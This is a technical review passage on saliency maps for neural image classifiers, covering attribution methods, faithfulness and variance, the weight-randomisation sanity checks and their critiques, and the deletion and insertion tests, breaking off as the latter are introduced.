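# Saliency maps for neural image classifiers: their faithfulness, their variance and the comparison with latent-variable models

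## What a saliency map is, and what faithfulness and variance mean

A saliency map is an array of numbers that scores how much each pixel of an image mattered when a neural network classified the image. Software usually displays it as a heat map over the image. Engineers and scientists use these maps to check whether a classifier reaches the right answer for an acceptable reason. In *Saliency Maps*, Sankaran (2026) describes how DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to distinguish COVID-19 patients from healthy people using chest radiographs. The map for one radiograph highlighted a hospital's tag in the top right corner. The tag correlated with the diagnosis because some hospitals supplied more of the sick patients than others. A shortcut is a feature like this tag, which predicts the label in the dataset but is not what the label is about.

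A saliency map is useful in this way only if it is faithful, meaning that its scores match what the network's output depends on, and has low variance, meaning that its scores would change little on a second attempt. Both terms need careful definitions because the methods for making maps compute different things.

### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to class probabilities. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe the standard design of the period. Each layer slides a set of learned filters over the output of the layer below and sets negative responses to zero, an operation called ReLU, with $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Some layers then keep only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. The responses of one filter at all positions form a feature map. The last layers combine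 the feature maps into one score $S_c(x)$ per class $c$, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Training adjusts the filters and weights until the correct class becomes probable on labelled images.

It matters whether a map explains a class's score or its probability, since the probability of "dog" can rise just because the score for "cat" falls. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) therefore used scores. Below, $f(x)$ is the output being explained, normally the score of one class, and $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$.

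The number that a method gives to a pixel or region is its attribution. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that finding attributions is an underdetermined problem. An image has thousands of pixels and the network produces one prediction, so infinitely many sets of attributions could account for that prediction. Every method therefore adds its own assumptions.

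### Five kinds of map

**The input gradient.** Simonyan and colleagues began from a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the size of each weight plainly measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image $x_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function, whose weights are the derivatives

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

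For a colour image, each pixel's value in this map is the largest absolute derivative of the score among the pixel's three colour channels. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. The absolute value discards the sign, so the map does not show whether increasing a pixel's value would raise or lower the score.

**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare the image with a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as a black image that stands for the absence of evidence. The method follows the straight line from baseline to image and accumulates the gradient on the way:

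$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Along this line, the rate of change of $f$ is the sum, over all pixels, of each partial derivative times $(x_i - x_i')$. Integrating this rate gives the total change in $f$, so the attributions add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this property gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the attributions still add up.

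The drawback is that the attributions depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the image has $x_i - x_i' = 0$ and receives zero attribution, even if the network relies on a dark pupil or a black stripe. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the zero baseline as often pathological for this kind of reason.

**Occlusion.** Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. For a patch $p$ the attribution is

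$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced by grey})$$

In one photograph, covering a Pomeranian's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian", and the most probable label became "tennis ball" because the picture also contained a ball. Occlusion requires no access to the network's interior, but the user must choose a patch size and a fill colour. The fill colour serves as a baseline.

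**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map there and $Z$ the number of positions in it. The method averages the gradient of the class score over positions to get one weight per feature map, then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

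For VGG and AlexNet networks, Grad-CAM produces a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph. With an input of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell corresponds to a 16 by 16 pixel block, so the smooth contours in published Grad-CAM images come from interpolation.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output $f(x)$ as a quantity of "relevance" and divide it backwards, layer by layer. Suppose unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$ and receives the weighted input $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ from unit $i$ below, with $z_j$ the total of these inputs plus the unit's bias, a learned constant. The basic rule passes down

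$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

and the relevance of unit $i$ is the sum of what it receives. If no relevance leaks out, the pixel scores add up to $f(x)$. Some does leak: the bias absorbs a share, and so does a small constant $\varepsilon$ that implementers add to the denominator to stop it from approaching zero. Another variant treats positive and negative inputs separately. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints and not as a single algorithm, so two correct implementations can yield different maps.

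### One function, several maps

A toy "image" of two pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), makes the differences visible. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\, 2x_1) + 0.5\,x_2$$

The first term rises with the brightness of pixel 1, reaches 1 at half brightness and stays there. For the image (1, 1) the score is 1.5.

At that image the first term is flat, so the derivative is 0 for pixel 1 and 0.5 for pixel 2, and the gradient map is (0, 0.5). Integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) use the derivatives at the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The derivative for pixel 1 is 2 while $\alpha$ is below one half and 0 afterwards, which integrates to 1. The derivative for pixel 2 is 0.5 throughout. The integrated gradients map is therefore (1, 0.5), and its total of 1.5 equals $f(1,1) - f(0,0)$. Occlusion to zero gives the same map, because $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 1$ for pixel 1 and $f(1,1) - f(1,0)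 = 0.5$ for pixel 2.

Sundararajan and colleagues regard the zero in the gradient map as a defect. In their own example, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, the gradient is also zero even though the output differs from its value at the baseline. But the zero is a defect only for someone who wants to know what happens when the pixel's evidence is absent. For someone who wants to know whether dimming pixel 1 slightly would change the score, the gradient correctly indicates that it would not. Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* also distinguishes maps that use only the gradient at the image from maps that compare the image with a reference.

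LRP's rule operates on a network's units, so applying it requires knowing more than the function the network computes. One network could compute the first term as $\text{ReLU}(2x_1) - \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 1)$ and another as $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - 2x_1)$. Under the basic rule, both networks give (0, 0.5), and the remaining 1 is assigned to bias terms. Bach and colleagues allow the bias's share to be redistributed among the unit's inputs. If each input gets an equal part, the first network gives (1, 0.5) and the second gives (0.5, 1), although they compute the same score for every image.

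| Map at (1, 1) | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.5 | How fast does the score change if one pixel changes very slightly? |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | How does the rise in score from an all-black image divide between the pixels? |
| Integrated gradients from (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | How does the rise divide if pixel 1 starts at half brightness? |
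| Occlusion to 0 | 1 | 0.5 | How far does the score fall if one pixel goes black? |
| LRP, basic rule | 0 | 0.5 | How do the weighted inputs share out the score, with biases keeping their part? |

Integrated gradients and occlusion agree here only because $f$ is a sum of one term per pixel. Sarpong and Commey use the product $x_1 x_2$ to show what happens when pixels interact. At the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give each pixel 1/2. Blackening either pixel lowers the score from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each pixel 1, and its attributions add up to twice the score.

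### Faithfulness depends on the intervention

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Nobody can observe that process directly in a network with millions of weights, so this report uses a testable definition. Faithfulness here is the degree to which attributions match what the network's output depends on, under a stated kind of change to the input. This change is called the intervention, and it can be a tiny shift in brightness, a grey square covering part of the image, or a replacement of the background.

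The stated intervention can decide which map wins. Sarpong and Commey set out a measure called infidelity, due to Yeh and colleagues. The tester draws a change $I$ at random, subtracts it from the image, and compares the actual drop in score with the drop that the attributions $\phi$ predict:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\Big(\sum_i I_i \phi_i - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

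In the toy function, darkening pixel 1 from 1 to 0.5 does not change the score. The gradient map correctly predicts a drop of 0, while the integrated-gradients map from (0, 0) predicts a drop of 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. Darkening the pixel to 0 lowers the score by 1. The gradient map then has a squared error of 1, and the integrated-gradients map has none. Which method is more faithful therefore depends on the intervention, so a claim that one is more faithful is incomplete unless it names the intervention.

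Interventions such as deleting pixels can produce an image unlike any in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score could fall for that reason alone. They found no empirical test that could distinguish artefacts of the altered images from faults in the network or the attribution method, so they turned to axioms such as completeness. Wang and colleagues consider the axioms desirable but doubt that they are enough to make an explanation meaningful. The toy example supports their doubt, because completeness holds for every baseline and so gives no basis for choosing one. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions.

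Plausibility, the degree to which a map looks right to a person, is separate from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with a system that has an extra component trained to imitate human-written explanations. Its output will convince readers but need not have any connection with how the system reached its decision. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, since people will act on it. Some maps are faithful but implausible, which is harder to recognise. Molnar shows a photograph of a dog beside a book. A network labelled the photograph "greyhound" with 35% probability, but the Grad-CAM map highlighted only the book. The map looks absurd, but the fault could lie in the method or in the network, and a reader cannot tell which by inspecting the picture.

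Comparing maps with boxes that people draw around objects has the same weakness. Selvaraju and colleagues turned maps into bounding boxes on the ImageNet photo collection and reported a localisation error of 56.5% for Grad-CAM against 61.1% for the input gradient, using each network's top prediction. These figures measure how well a map finds the object, so they are evidence about faithfulness only if the network relies on the object, which is often uncertain. For the radiograph with the hospital tag, a faithful map would score badly because it would lie almost wholly outside any box that a radiologist drew around the lungs. Sundararajan and colleagues give a milder example, an image of a cabbage butterfly in which some of the attribution fell on the leaf beneath it.

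### Two sources of variance

Attributions can also change when the image stays the same. Some methods, including SmoothGrad, LIME, RISE and sampled versions of SHAP, use random draws, so a second run on the same network and image gives a somewhat different map. This variation is explainer variance. Retraining variance is the variation that comes from training the network again with another random seed or another sample of the data.

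Let $A$ be the attribution of one pixel in one image and $\theta$ the trained network, itself a random outcome of training. The law of total variance splits the variance of $A$ exactly in two:

$$\text{Var}(A) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\text{Var}(A \mid \theta)\big] + \text{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid \theta]\big)$$

The first term is the explainer variance within a network, averaged over networks. The second is the retraining variance, which measures how far apart the networks' mean attributions are. The first term is zero for a method without random draws, such as the plain gradient.

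Suppose training produces the toy function $f$ half the time and $g(x_1, x_2) = 0.5\,x_1 + x_2$ the other half. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) give pixel 1 an attribution of 1 in the first network and 0.5 in the second. If the software also adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 per run, the explainer variance is 0.04 and the retraining variance is 0.0625. Averaging 100 independent runs per network reduces the explainer variance to 0.0004 but does not change the retraining variance. An experimenter who makes only one map per retrained network cannot separate the two variances. With $N$ runs per network, the spread of the averages still includes $1/N$ of the explainer variance.

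The second term reflects real differences between networks, not noise. The networks $f$ and $g$ give the same score to (0, 0) and the same score to (1, 1). If every training image has both pixels black or both white, the images give no reason to prefer one network over the other, however many there are. But for the image (1, 0), $f$ gives 1 and $g$ gives 0.5. Their maps differ because the networks have learned to use redundant evidence in different proportions.

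How far this reading holds depends on the method. Sundararajan and colleagues require a method to give equal attributions to any two networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs, and they call this implementation invariance. The gradient and integrated gradients meet this requirement, so if either gives different maps for two networks, the networks compute different functions, though the difference may be too slight to affect accuracy. LRP does not meet it in general, as the two versions of the toy network showed, and Sarpong and Commey count it as invariant only for standard rules on particular architectures. Grad-CAM depends on the feature maps of one internal layer, which can differ between networks with the same outputs. For LRP and Grad-CAM, some of the retraining variance may therefore come from internal differences that do not affect any prediction.

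Low variance is not a sign of faithfulness, because a procedure that ignored the network and traced the edges in the photograph would return the same map after every retraining.

### Local maps and global factors

A saliency map is a local explanation, which means it explains one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Simonyan and colleagues produced both kinds in their 2013 paper. Besides saliency maps, they computed an artificial image for each class that gave the class a high score and was not tied to any particular photograph.

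Averaging many local maps does not reliably produce a global one. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, note that a score of 5 can mean different things in different samples. In the toy function, the gradient for pixel 1 is 0 at the image (1, 1) and 2 at (0.25, 1), so the average, 1, is correct for neither image. Position also matters in photographs, because the same pixel may show a bird in one picture and sky in another.

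Latent-variable models start from the dataset. Such a model describes each image $x$ by a few unobserved numbers $z = (z_1, \dots, z_m)$, the latent factors, and a learned mapping from those numbers back to pixels. It consists of a prior $p(z)$, which states how the factors vary across the dataset, and a distribution $p(x \mid z)$, which states what images a given setting of the factors produces. Together they assign a probability to any image:

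$$p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz$$

Fitting the model means choosing a mapping that makes the observed images probable. Bayes' rule then gives $p(z \mid x)$, the probability distribution over factor values $z$ given an image $x$.

The simplest case is linear, $x = \mu + Wz + \text{noise}$, where $\mu$ is the average image. Each column of $W$ is an image-sized array. Raising factor $k$ by one unit adds column $k$ to any image, so that one array shows the factor's effect on the entire dataset. For handwritten digits, a factor might correspond to slant or stroke thickness. More flexible versions, such as the Gaussian process latent variable model and the variational autoencoder, use a nonlinear mapping, and the pixels that a factor changes may depend on the starting image. The analyst therefore varies one factor from several starting images and checks whether the same kind of change recurs.

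A latent-variable model fitted to images alone describes the images but not how a classifier responds to them. To connect the two, an analyst can generate an image from $z$, change one factor, generate the image again, and record how the classifier's score changes. This is an intervention in the sense used above, but it changes many pixels in a coordinated way instead of covering some with a grey square, and a good generator keeps the altered image closer to the classifier's training images. However, the analyst can vary only what the model has captured. A small hospital tag occupies few pixels and adds little to the likelihood of a radiograph, so a model with few factors may leave it out, while an occlusion map of a single radiograph could reveal the tag's effect on the classifier's score.

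## Replacing the network's weights with random ones

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in a photograph without using a neural network, yet its output can look much like a saliency map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the two for an ImageNet classifier in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The closest match came from guided backpropagation, a popular method that computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero each time the backward pass goes through a ReLU. A map that resembles an edge detector's output might contain hardly any information about the network. To test this, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones and checked whether the map changed.

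### Random weights and shuffled labels

The main experiment used Inception v3, a deep convolutional network whose five most probable labels include the correct one for 93.9% of ImageNet test photographs. The experimenters first replaced the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random draws from a truncated normal distribution. They made a new map of the same photograph and compared it with the original map. Then they randomised the next block down as well, and continued until no trained weights remained, a procedure called cascading randomisation. In a variant, they randomised a single layer and left the others as trained. They also tested small convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST (handwritten digits on a black background) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing in the same format).

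In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 8, and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of them. A network can do this only by memorising the labels, and its accuracy on new images stays at chance. If a saliency method produces similar maps for this network and for one trained on the true labels, those maps cannot explain how images relate to labels.

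The experimenters compared the maps using four measures of similarity. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order in which two maps rank the pixels, one computed on signed attributions and the other on absolute values. For ImageNet they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches by their means, variances and covariance, and a correlation between histograms of edge directions. To calibrate the measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

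The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Under random weights, guided backpropagation hardly changed, and neither did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. For a network that estimates a child's age from a skeletal radiograph, the guided backpropagation maps before and after full randomisation were virtually indistinguishable. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation map changed visibly but still gave positive attributions to most of the digit.

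For integrated gradients and gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's derivative by its value, the result depended on the measure. A bird's shape stayed visible after several blocks had been randomised, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Results for Grad-CAM also varied by measure. On SSIM, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two methods as fully passing, and notes that some measures distinguished trained from randomised networks even when their maps looked alike.

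### Why a digit keeps its outline

The split result for gradient times input comes from the multiplication, which gives a pixel of value zero an attribution of zero whatever the weights are. An example is a row of six pixels that crosses the stroke of a digit, with one invented gradient for a trained network and another for one with random weights.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
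| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained weights | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gradient, random weights | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Gradient times input, trained | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.7 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, random | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0 |

The absolute values of the two gradients are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.03. Multiplying each gradient by the input raises this correlation to 0.81, because both maps are then zero in the same three places. If the signs are kept, the correlation after multiplication is 0.03 again. Integrated gradients from a black baseline also multiply by the input, so they are zero in the same places.

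The effect persists in photographs, although few of their pixels are exactly zero. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied ImageNet photographs separately by two random vectors instead of gradients, and the two products still resembled each other because the photograph dominated both.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the similarity comes from this factor. They call integrated gradients "global" with the factor $(x_i - x_i')$ and "local" without it, which is unrelated to the distinction between local and global explanations. Under cascading randomisation of an Inception network, the local maps looked random from the third stage on, and their SSIM was about half that of the global maps. Both versions changed on a text classifier, where the software sums attributions over the many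 numbers that represent each word, and positive and negative terms tend to cancel.

So integrated gradients fails the test largely because of how its maps are displayed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who showed that the method passes when the comparison keeps the signs. The zeros are correct if the stated intervention is to turn a pixel black, since a pixel that is already black then has no effect in any network. But a reader who sees a clean digit in an unsigned heat map learns nothing from its outline about which network produced the map. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the factor, though the maps without it no longer satisfy completeness.

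### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the input, so its failure needs another explanation. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) found one in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* by analysing a small convolutional network with random weights.

Consider one image patch $y$ and $N$ random filters $w_i$, whose entries come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. Each filter feeds a class score through a random weight $v_i$ from the same distribution:

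$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\, \text{ReLU}(w_i^\top y)$$

The gradient with respect to the patch is the sum of $v_i w_i$ over the active filters, those with $w_i^\top y > 0$. Active filters all point to the same side as the patch, so their sideways components cancel on average and the component along $y$ remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_i\,\mathbf{1}(w_i^\top y > 0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

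In the plain gradient, $v_i$ is positive as often as negative, so the terms cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation replaces $v_i$ with $\max(0, v_i)$, whose average is also $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The terms now add up to roughly $N c^2/2\pi$ times the direction of the patch. The same thing happens at every position, so the map approximately redraws the photograph, whatever the class.

Convolutional networks show the effect so clearly because their filters cover small patches, and the number of filters needed grows with patch size. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that an error below 0.1 requires on the order of 1,000 filters. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters produced a better picture than a random fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, each of which receives the whole image.

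The argument is less rigorous for trained networks, because their filters are not normally distributed. Their early filters respond mainly to edges, so the map redraws only the patches that pass through these filters, which Nie and colleagues call partial recovery. They tested this on VGG-16, a standard ImageNet network. Replacing the trained dense layers with random ones, while keeping the trained convolutional layers below them, barely changed the guided backpropagation map. Over 10,000 images, switching from one randomly chosen class to another changed the gradient map far more than the guided backpropagation map.

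### Rules that converge to a single pattern

LRP has a variant, the $z^+$ rule, with a different route to the same trouble. The rule passes relevance down only along positive contributions $z_{ij}^+ = \max(0, z_{ij})$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}\, R_j$$

Each layer therefore multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and the whole backward pass is a product of such matrices. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) prove in *When Explanations Lie* that, under mild conditions, a long product of this kind converges to a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single column. The backward pass then produces the same pattern at the input whatever relevance it starts with at the output, up to a scale factor that disappears when software normalises the map.

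A small case shows how fast this can happen. Suppose each layer has two units and distributes relevance by the matrix

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

If all relevance starts on the first class, (1, 0), the result after one layer is (0.8, 0.2). If it all starts on the second, (0, 1), the result is (0.3, 0.7). After five layers the two results are about (0.61, 0.39) and (0.58, 0.42), and after ten both round to (0.60, 0.40), so the map no longer shows which class it was supposed to explain.

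Sixt and colleagues found this in practice on a photograph containing a cat and a dog, where the $z^+$ maps of VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were almost identical. Of the eight modified backpropagation methods they analysed, only DeepLIFT did not converge. It propagates differences from a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance mix. When they removed the mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. LRP's basic rule does not converge either, because its matrices have negative entries. In a ReLU network without biases, this rule equals gradient times input. Convergence is also slower across a convolutional layer than across a dense one, because each filter covers only a small area. A map can therefore lose information about the class and still keep some about position.

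Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, bring guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule under one theory. Both methods discard terms in the backward pass, which increases the agreement between the relevance and the layer's activations. Repeating this at each layer down to the input increases the cosine similarity between the map and the image. For a random network with one hidden layer, they prove that the map approximates the image under weaker assumptions than Nie and colleagues needed. They interpret such a map as a picture of the input information that the network uses, not as a set of pixel scores. This interpretation explains why a map can be informative about a trained network's filters and still be nearly useless for telling two classes apart.

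### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of task may have decided the result. In an MNIST image the digit is the only object. A random network that responds to the digit at all will produce a map of the digit, and a correct map of the trained network looks the same. In causal terms the task is a confounder, since it determines both the trained weights and the images on which the experimenter compares the maps. Yona and Greenfeld propose averaging the difference between the trained network's map and the random network's map over several tasks $t$ that could have produced the image:

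$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ the random network.

They then built tasks in which the correct map differs from a picture of the whole object. In one, they deleted the bottom half of a digit with probability one half, and the network had to detect the deletion. In another, some digits shared the image with a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, each with 99% accuracy. A third task paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from one group of classes determined the label. In every task, guided backpropagation gave different maps for the trained and random networks. In the tasks with two objects, it highlighted the object that determined the label.

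These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is always independent of the weights, but they fit the theory of partial recovery. If the convolutional layers learn to filter out baboons, a map that redraws what passes through those layers will omit the baboon. The evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, and the third network reached only about 77% accuracy. More importantly, the near-identical maps for cat and dog came from one trained network, so the choice of task for the random network cannot explain them.

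Binder and colleagues attack the procedure itself, starting with the similarity measure. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance within a patch and $C_2$ a small constant. With variances of 0.04 and $C_2 = 0.0009$, a covariance of 0.03 makes the factor 0.75, and a covariance of zero makes it 0.01. Two maps of independent noise have zero covariance, so a method that ignores the network and returns fresh noise gets a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives the gradient map an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

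Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network's computation in place. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, nothing above them can depend on it, and a faithful map should give it zero before and after. Where lower layers respond strongly, the effect tends to survive too. Binder and colleagues consider a random unit that receives large activations and small ones, with the large at least $K$ times the small. Given a positive contribution from the large activations, the chance that the small ones contribute more is at most

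$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{small}}}{n_{\text{large}}}}\right)$$

For $K = 10$ and equal numbers of small and large activations, this is about 3%. It rises to 25% if the small ones outnumber the large ones by a hundred to one, so the strength of the argument depends on the network.

Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve still more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network. This defence of maps that change little works for a single layer but less well for a cascade. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy fell to chance as soon as the first layer in the sequence was randomised.

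Binder and colleagues also report that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants beat the gradient methods when the experimenter blurs the highlighted regions and measures the fall in the network's output. They accept that a map should respond to the weights, and conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on a map, but that a larger effect does not make one method better than another.

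### Repaired versions

Hedström and colleagues tried to remove these defects in two ways. Their smooth version of the test averages the maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, for both the original and the randomised network, before comparing them. Averaging removes some of the noise that had lowered the similarity scores of gradient methods. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. By this measure, noise accounts for a small part of the original difference.

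The order of randomisation mattered more. Starting from the bottom layer destroys the activations that all the layers above depend on. Accuracy fell to chance equally fast in both orders, but similarity fell faster from the bottom up. The $z^+$ rule and guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected by random weights, changed clearly when randomisation started at the bottom.

Their efficient version drops pairwise similarity altogether. It sorts the attributions of a map $e$ into 100 bins by value and computes the entropy $\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of attributions in bin $i$. The score is the relative rise in entropy after full randomisation, with $\hat e$ the new map:

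$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

The idea is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. This reversed the 2018 order. Purely random maps, included as a control, ranked lower than under the original test, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked below them.

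The entropy score has its own weakness, because a histogram doesn't include the positions of the attributions. If randomisation moved every attribution to a different pixel without changing its value, the score would be zero, as it would for an unchanged map.

Hedström and colleagues assessed the reliability of all three tests by disturbing the images and the networks slightly or severely and checking whether the scores responded as they should. In each of 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, one of the repaired tests did best. The tests' average reliability scores ranged only from 0.52 to 0.74 on a scale where 1 is ideal, and many differences were within the error. Every method's saliency maps changed to some degree under randomisation, so all the methods pass the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend. With these repairs, the randomisation test no longer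 supports the 2018 ranking and hardly separates the methods.

### What a pass establishes

Researchers still use the original procedure to support new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, an image classifier that processes a picture in patches. The paper reports that the rank correlations between maps before and after cascading randomisation are low, and concludes from this that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

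A saliency map can pass the randomisation test and still highlight the wrong pixels. For example, suppose the pixels of every gradient map are shuffled in the same fixed way. The rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation is the same with or without the shuffle, so the shuffled map passes whenever the gradient map does. Yet it assigns almost every attribution to the wrong pixel. A pass therefore shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it depends on them correctly. To test that, an experimenter has to keep the trained network, change the pixels that the map highlights, and measure how the output changes.

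## Deleting the highlighted pixels

If a saliency map ranks the pixels correctly, erasing the highest-ranked pixels should lower the network's output quickly. Bach and colleagues outlined a test based on this principle in 2015. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) developed it into two measures, deletion and insertion, which researchers still report for new saliency methods.

### The deletion and insertion tests

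The deletion test scores the map of one image in three steps.

1. Record the probability that the network gives to its predicted class for the intact image.
2. Set the pixels with the highest attributions to zero, a fixed number at a time, and record the probability after each step.
3. When every pixel is zero, plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

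A small area under the curve means that the probability fell early. Suppose an experimenter removes the pixels of one image in four steps, once in the order given by a saliency map and once in random order.

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the map's order | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| In random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

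Each step covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, and its height is the average of the probabilities at its two ends. The area under the map's curve is therefore 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.30, and the same calculation for random order gives 0.55.

The insertion test does the reverse, starting from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restoring the original pixels, highest attributions first, so a large area under the curve is good. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred copy because pixels restored on a plain grey canvas have sharp borders, and the classifier might mistake an oval region for a balloon. They do not use blur for deletion, because a good classifier can infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings.

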